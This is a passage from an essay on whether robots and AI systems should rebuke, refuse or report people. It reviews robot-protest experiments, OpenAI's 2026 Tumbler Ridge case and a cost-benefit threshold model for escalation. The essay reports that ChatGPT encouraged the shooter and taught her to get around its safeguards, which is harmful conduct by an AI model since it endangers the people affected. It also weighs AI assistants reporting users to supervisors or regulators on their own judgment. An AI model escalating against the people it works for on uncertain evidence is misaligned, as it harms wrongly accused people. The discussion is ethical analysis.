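Standing to blame someone does not include the right to restrain them. The mother of a murdered girl has as much standing as anyone to blame the killer, but she may not lock him in her cellar. Restraining people needs its own justification, from an emergency or from legal authority. Even if a robot had perfect standing to blame, that would not permit it to use force, still less to punish.

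A robot can warn someone who is about to cause harm without rebuking him. Suppose a man walks unsteadily from a party towards his car. The robot can give him a reason to hand over the keys by telling him that he has had six drinks and his reactions will be slow. If it tells him to be ashamed of himself, he may argue about its right to say so and still try to drive. If the facts don't persuade him, the robot can call his wife, who does have standing to be angry with him.

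## Machines that rebuke or report people

The robot at the party talks to the drunk man before it calls his wife. He can answer what it says to him, but he may never learn what it tells someone else about him, and he can't prevent what follows. Researchers have run experiments on how people react when a robot objects directly to their conduct. Much of the recent argument about machines that report people concerns a school shooting in Canada in February 2026. After the shooting, an AI company had to explain why it had not told the police about a user.

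### Robots that object to an order

Briggs and Scheutz, whose Nao robot refused to walk off an edge, have also studied how a robot's objection affects the person giving the order. *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot* (Zhu, Williams and colleagues, 2020) cites Briggs and Scheutz's 2014 finding that humanoid robots could get people to abandon a questionable task by refusing or by showing distress. The finding is based on how often people completed the task, not only on what they told a researcher.

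Briggs, Gessell and colleagues (2014), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, tested whether pity for a humanlike body explains how people respond to a robot's protest. The robot that protested at a command was a small humanoid for some participants and did not look human for others. Initial results showed no significant difference in how people behaved or in how much agency they attributed to the robot. This counts against pity for a humanlike body as the whole explanation, although failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists. Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz, in *When Robots Object*, report evidence that putting the objection into words helps, but that the robot need not speak them aloud.

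These results don't show whether people gave in for a good reason. Suppose a technician has to dismantle a robot with a faulty battery, and it begs him not to. If distress can sway people who are about to do wrong, it may also sway him, and the battery may catch fire. To find out whether protest improves people's decisions, researchers would have to include orders that the robot ought to obey, and count how often its protests made people withdraw those too.

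Protesting also requires less judgement than rebuking. A robot can say "Please don't do this to me" without implying that the person is behaving badly, but "You shouldn't ask me to do that" does imply it.

### What a robot's question gives away

A robot can affect people's moral views without intending to comment on them. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, noticed a flaw in how robots handled unclear orders. When an order could mean two things, the software asked which one the person meant before checking whether either was acceptable. If someone told such a robot to punch Sean, and it knew two men called Sean, it would ask which one to punch. The question would make the robot sound willing to punch someone, even if its moral reasoning system would never allow it. If it then refused to punch one Sean, it still would not have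 ruled out punching the other.

Jackson and Williams tested the effect on 58 Americans recruited online, after excluding two who failed an attention check. Everyone watched a video in which a man asks Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, whether a colleague's experiment is still running. Pepper says the experiment has been running all night on one of the computers, so viewers can infer that the computers matter. Participants then rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer, and how permissible they believed the robot would think it was, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible).

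They then watched one of two versions of a second video. The man asks Pepper to inspect the computer in one version and to knock it over in the other. In both, Pepper asks whether he means the computer on the left or the one on the right. Each version had 29 viewers, who then answered the same two questions again.

Both ratings rose more among people who had seen the "knock over" version than among those who had seen the harmless one. The difference was about one standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. If the changes in each group followed a bell curve, a typical viewer of the "knock over" version shifted further towards "permissible" than about 85% of the other group. The estimate is rough because there were so few participants, and the plausible range for people's own views is about 0.5 to 1.6 standard deviations. The average rating had started between about 1.8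 and 2.6, so a shift of this size doesn't necessarily mean that people ended up approving.

It is less clear that the robot's question caused the shift. Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the man's request might have caused it, since viewers who see someone calmly ask for a computer to be knocked over may conclude that there is nothing wrong with doing so. Their design can't separate the two explanations, because no group saw the robot refuse the destructive request or do nothing in response. The study also measured only questionnaire answers given straight after a ten-second video.

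They also wonder what people inferred. Some viewers may have decided that damaging important equipment was acceptable after all, and others that these computers were not important. The second group would have changed their judgement of the harm but not their moral rules, and they might be right, since people do throw old computers away. The paper's title fits only the first group.

The software is easy to improve even if the experiment leaves doubts. The robot can check every possible meaning of an order before it asks anything. If both computers are running experiments, it refuses. If one of them is scrap, it can ask, "Do you mean the broken one?", which clarifies the order without suggesting that it would wreck the other.

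A robot that says nothing may also seem to approve, depending on what people expect of it. Suppose an apprentice is pouring solvent down a sink and thinks there is a 50% chance that this is against the rules. If the robot beside him objects to 80% of the violations it sees and never objects to anything the rules allow, its silence should lower his estimate to about 17%. If it objects to only 10% of violations, its silence should lower his estimate to about 47%. If it never comments on anyone's conduct, his estimate should stay at 50%.

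A robot that often speaks up also gives people a reason to rely on its silence. That is fine if the robot would have objected to a misuse of the solvent. But it may have been facing the other way, or its makers may have taught it about theft and not about chemicals. The apprentice is then reassured even though the robot never judged the act. A company that sells a robot able to rebuke people should at least make clear which wrongs the robot looks for.

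### Whether a robot should try to make people ashamed

Jackson and Williams list three better replies to the order about the computer. The robot could ask, "Do you really want me to knock over a computer?" It could say that it can't harm laboratory equipment. Or it could tell the man that he shouldn't ask for this because it is wrong. The last reply is a rebuke, and Zhu and colleagues argue that a morally competent robot must be willing to deliver one, even when that is impolite.

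Their case draws on early Confucian ethics, in which a person's duties come from roles such as parent, minister or friend. Friends are supposed to be demanding, and someone who sees a friend going wrong and says something pleasant has let the friend down. A robot that lives or works with a person for years has a role somewhat like a friend's, and people tend to treat it as a moral agent. On this view, it should care about the kind of person its companion is becoming. A rebuke may make him feel ashamed, and Confucians regard the capacity for shame as the beginning of a virtue. The long-term aim is for him to learn to criticise himself, so that he no longer needs the robot to do it.

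Zhu and colleagues say that a robot's rebuke should be timely, which usually means giving it when the person makes the request, before any harm is done. The robot should also expect the rebuke to help. This second condition makes this kind of blame very different from punishment. If a man has done something dreadful but a rebuke would only make him angrier, the robot should keep quiet, even though he may deserve the rebuke. The robot therefore needs to judge whether he did wrong and predict how he will respond to a rebuke.

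The comparison with friendship is weaker than it looks, because friends can rebuke each other. As the earlier discussion of standing to blame suggested, a robot can demand an apology but has little to lose when someone demands one from it. Zhu and colleagues would probably reply that the person's improvement is what matters. That could justify the robot's remark as a kind of training, but the remark would then be more like a coach's correction than a friend's reproach.

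Scholars also disagree about whether shame improves people. Elder (2023), in *Robots, Rebukes, and Relationships*, notes that much English-language philosophy and psychology presumes that shame is largely destructive, while Confucian philosophy and many East Asian communities associate it with moral development. She sees experiments with robots as a chance to study shame without some of the complications of human relationships. If a colleague rebukes you, you may worry that she will tell others or stop inviting you to lunch. A robot's rebuke need not raise those worries, so an experimenter can more easily isolate the effects of shame.

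Zhu and colleagues offer an argument and some hypotheses without running an experiment, but several of the studies they review bear on how a robot should speak. In one, a robot working with a team responded to rudeness with remarks such as "Whoa, man, that was inappropriate", which made people more aware that someone had been rude. In another, people found a robot more likeable and its replies more appropriate when its response matched the offence in severity. Research on persuasion between humans found that blunt statements work better on people who already think an issue is important, while polite ones work better on people who don't.

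If that last result carries over to robots, a rebuke works best on people who already agree with it. A nurse who knows she should wash her hands but is about to skip it in a hurry may respond well to "Wash your hands!", while a visitor who sees little point in hospital hygiene is more likely to respond to a polite explanation. Rebukes could still be useful, since a lot of wrongdoing comes from haste and temptation, but they would be a poor way to change anyone's moral views.

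A rebuke also does more harm than a refusal when the robot has misunderstood. Suppose the computer is scrap. If the robot says, "I can't damage laboratory equipment," the man can explain that it's going in the skip, and the robot can go ahead. If the robot tells him that his request is wrong, he can still correct it, but it has accused him of something he didn't do and owes him an apology.

### Telling someone else

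A false rebuke insults one person, who can reply at once. A false report can do more harm, because it goes to someone who may not have seen what happened and may have the power to dismiss or arrest the person accused.

Suppose an army sends a robot on patrol with five soldiers to watch for violations of the laws of war, and its camera records one of them striking a prisoner. The other soldiers may say nothing out of loyalty or fear, but the robot has neither and will report what it recorded. That report would be valuable to a prisoner with no other witness on his side, and soldiers who know the robot will report them may also behave better.

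But the soldiers might stop trusting the robot and leave it in the truck. If it also detects bombs, someone could die as a result. The soldiers would have less reason to leave it behind if they knew in advance exactly what it records and who sees the footage.

The robot could also be wrong. It may have seen the blow but missed the knife the prisoner was reaching for. *Blame, What is it Good For?*, a paper arguing that robots need blame as a social mechanism, points out that even a perfect moral reasoner can be led to bad outcomes if it misperceives something or people deceive it. The army can reduce this risk by having the robot preserve the footage for an investigator without naming anyone as guilty. The investigator could then interview the prisoner and look for the knife, which the robot probably couldn't do.

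An AI model that works in an office has a worse problem if it sees only the files, because it has to judge people from evidence that anyone with access to those files could have invented. Suppose a model that keeps a company's accounts finds large payments to a supplier with no address. The payments may be fraud. They may also be part of a confidential purchase or an exercise set up by the auditors, or a rival may have planted false records to get the finance director into trouble. A human bookkeeper could ask a colleague, or remember that the director had mentioned the purchase at lunch.

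### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed five pupils and a member of staff at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. Police say she had already killed her mother and half-brother at home. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her account on its chatbot, ChatGPT, because of what she wrote there, but it had not told the police.

The company's handling of the account had three stages, and different software or people were responsible for each:

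1. **The automated flag.** In June 2025, OpenAI's monitoring software picked out the account. According to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*, OpenAI described the category as "furtherance of violent activities".
2. **The human review.** About a dozen employees examined the messages, in which she had described violent scenes involving guns over several days. Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal, says that some of them saw a possible real threat and wanted to tell the Canadian authorities. Others doubted that the case met the required standard.
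3. **The decision about the police.** The company's leadership decided not to report her. A spokeswoman said that a report would have required "a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

OpenAI said it set a high standard for reporting users to the police to protect their privacy and to avoid the distress that a police visit can cause when there is no strong evidence of a threat. Both concerns are real, since many people write violent stories or tell a chatbot about a rage they will never act on.

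O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to the Canadian government that the reviewers had to determine whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether the account warranted a report to the police. The first question is about past conduct, while the second requires a judgement about future harm. OpenAI concluded that the user had broken the rules but did not find "credible and imminent planning", so it banned her and told nobody.

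The ban did not protect anyone in Tumbler Ridge, and it may have made the banned user harder to watch. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after her name became public. A company that bans users can no longer watch them unless it recognises them when they return. Waiting for signs of "imminent" danger after a ban is therefore risky, because the user may show those signs somewhere else.

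People still dispute who decided not to tell the police, and no court has settled the question. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that people who were present at the shooting filed thirty complaints in September. They allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the public relations and policy team overruled them. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, denies that public relations or political factors played any part, and says that the investigators and the legal department report to him. If the allegation is true, the people best placed to judge the harm did so, and somebody else set their judgement aside for a reason unrelated to harm. If Kwon is right, the company made a difficult judgement and got it wrong.

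### What the chatbot said

Software separate from the chatbot flagged the account, but the chatbot's replies to the account's owner have since become part of the controversy. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) reports that ChatGPT told her, "You can still be twisted," and "Just be clever about it." According to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), the conversations show that the chatbot taught her how to get around its safeguards.

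Pepper only implied that it was willing to help when it asked which computer to knock over. These replies went much further, because they advised her on how to carry on. An experiment with 58 people and a video can't show whether the replies affected what she did. But it would be strange to design a system that reports a user to human reviewers while the chatbot she is talking to encourages her. The chatbot was the only part of the system that could have objected at the time, and it could have done so without predicting a shooting.

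OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how the company trains its chatbot to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence. Users can still discuss violence for historical, educational or preventive reasons, though the chatbot may leave out operational details. If a user is in distress, it should try to calm the situation and direct them to crisis services or someone they trust. OpenAI says its general approach comes from its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and aims to give users as much help and freedom as possible while limiting harm.

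The chatbot can do all this without expressing blame, but it has to recognise when a conversation is moving towards real violence. OpenAI says this may become clear only over a long conversation or several separate ones. For example, a novelist may ask how a character would get a gun into a school. If he then asks about the doors of a particular school and when its pupils have lunch, the chatbot has reason to stop helping, even if he really is writing a novel.

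### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referring cases to the police. In her letter of 26 February 2026, O'Leary wrote that a case can now qualify even if the user never mentions the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. She said that under the new rules OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June. The company also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

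OpenAI has hardly changed the wording of its standard, but the evidence that can meet it has changed. In April, the company still said that it notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Someone who spends several days writing about shooting people, without naming a school or a date, might not have met the standard before but can now.

O'Leary's letter suggests that at least part of this revision came before the shooting, since she says OpenAI began working with outside experts on its criteria "several months ago". She doesn't mention any attempt to recheck accounts the company had closed under the old rules. A company that decides its standard for reporting was too strict has a reason to recheck the people it narrowly decided not to report. If reviewers had applied the new criteria to the cases they had argued about most, they might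 have looked at this one again.

These promises have not satisfied everyone. Canada's justice minister warned that regulation could follow if OpenAI did not act quickly (The Decoder, *OpenAI promises Canada tighter safety protocols*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April (The Next Web, *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police*, 2026). In September the province sued the company in California for failing to warn the police (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026).

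### How sure a machine should be

A machine that suspects someone of wrongdoing can refuse to help, warn the person, tell a supervisor or tell outsiders. How sure it should be before taking a step depends on how much good the step would do if the suspicion is right and how much damage it would do if the suspicion is wrong.

Suppose an AI assistant handles paperwork for a company that maintains lifts. An engineer asks it to file safety certificates, and it notices that he signed off six lifts in six towns within an hour. He may be inventing the inspections, or he may do the inspections all week and sign the forms on Friday. Let *p* be the probability that he is inventing them, *B* the harm that a step prevents if he is, and *M* the damage that it does if he isn't. The step is worth taking when

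*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *M*

which is the same as saying that *p* must be greater than *M* / (*M* + *B*). The figures below are invented, and each *B* counts only what the step adds to the ones above it.

| What the assistant does | Harm prevented if it is right (*B*) | Damage if it is wrong (*M*) | How sure it must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to file the certificates | 20 | 1: the paperwork is late | 5% |
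| Warns the engineer that the times look false | 10 | 2: he is offended | 17% |
| Tells his supervisor | 40 | 20: he comes under suspicion at work | 33% |
| Tells the safety regulator | 25 | 225: an official investigation, and perhaps his career | 90% |

An assistant that is 40% sure should therefore withhold the certificates, warn the engineer and tell his supervisor, but not report him to the regulator. The regulator's row has a low *B* because a decent supervisor will usually deal with the problem. If the supervisor ordered the false certificates himself, telling him does no good, and the regulator could prevent all 65 units. The assistant would then have to be 78% sure, a lower threshold but still a high one.

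Less drastic steps can also provide evidence. When the assistant warns the engineer, he can say that he always does his forms on Friday, and the assistant can check whether last week's certificates show the same pattern. An assistant that went straight to the regulator would not hear this explanation. But a warning may do more harm than good if the suspect would use it to destroy evidence or hurt someone sooner.

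When lives are at stake, the certainty needed to justify a report falls sharply. If telling outsiders could prevent 2,000 units of harm, and a mistaken report still causes 225, the threshold is about 10%. On these figures, a company that waits until it thinks an attack is more likely than not waits too long. But at a 10% threshold, as many as nine in ten of the people it reports may have had no intention of hurting anyone, and with hundreds of millions of users, that could be a great many people.

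A school counsellor who hears a pupil say something alarming can wait for clearer signs of danger, because she can talk to him again tomorrow. Once OpenAI had closed the account, it no longer expected to see what the user wrote next, so it had much less reason to require that a threat be imminent before reporting it.

### What the police already know

How certain a machine must be before it reports someone also depends on who receives the report, because the recipient may know things the machine doesn't. OpenAI's reviewers had the Tumbler Ridge suspect's messages, while the police had records of their visits to her home. According to Financial Express, officers had gone there several times over concerns about her mental health, and guns had at one point been temporarily removed from the house.

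Suppose, again with invented figures, that the messages alone suggest a 2% chance of an attack, and that a police record of this kind is ten times as common among people who go on to attack as among people who write similar messages and don't. Someone with both pieces of evidence should put the chance at about 17%. Neither the company nor the police would reach that figure alone. This is a reason for the company to tell the police even when it is less certain than it would need to be to accuse the person. Still, a report in June might not have prevented the shooting, since the police might have visited once more and found nothing.

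The report's wording matters. "On four separate days, this user described shooting people" may be true even if she would never hurt anyone, but "This user is planning a shooting" is false if she isn't. A report limited to facts leaves people with more evidence to judge whether she is dangerous. It can still frighten her, and officers who come to her door expecting an armed attacker could injure or kill her.

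An intermediary could filter reports before they reach the police. When OpenAI finds images of child sexual abuse, it reports them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American organisation that reviews the reports and passes them to law enforcement. A similar body for threats of violence could compare reports from several companies and notice when the same person appears in more than one. Its job would be harder because possessing an abuse image is generally a crime in itself, while a description of a shooting may be a threat, a confession, a nightmare or part of a novel.

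For some users, a parent or trusted contact may be a better person to alert than the police. OpenAI can notify the parents of teenagers with linked accounts when its software and reviewers find signs of acute distress, and it gives them only the information they need to keep their child safe. In April it was also planning to let adults name a trusted contact. A woman who names her sister has agreed in advance that the machine may alert her sister about her, which removes much of the objection to its doing so. A mistaken alert might cause some awkwardness between them. But someone planning an attack can choose not to name a contact, so the feature will mostly help people who want to be stopped.

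### Who should decide

In the Tumbler Ridge case, every stage after the automated flag involved people, which seems right for reports to the police. Human reviewers can disagree with each other, as these did, and someone can question them later about what they knew. A chatbot that called the police itself could do so within seconds, but it could also repeat a mistake in thousands of conversations before anyone noticed.

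Human review is a weak safeguard if the reviewers' employer has the wrong incentives. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the only people looking at safety systems are the people who make money from them. He wants the law to require companies to report violent threats. A company that fears bad publicity may report too little, as the plaintiffs allege, but after facing dozens of lawsuits for not reporting someone, it may begin to report almost everyone, because the people it wrongly reports are less likely to sue, or even to find out.

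A legal duty to report would have the same weakness if it punished companies only for failing to report. A better law would require companies to publish how many people they report and how many of those reports were mistaken, so that outsiders can see mistaken reports as well as missed ones. People who are reported also need a way to respond. OpenAI lets users appeal its enforcement decisions, and a successful appeal can restore a banned account. An appeal can't undo a police visit, but it could at least correct the record that the next officer reads.
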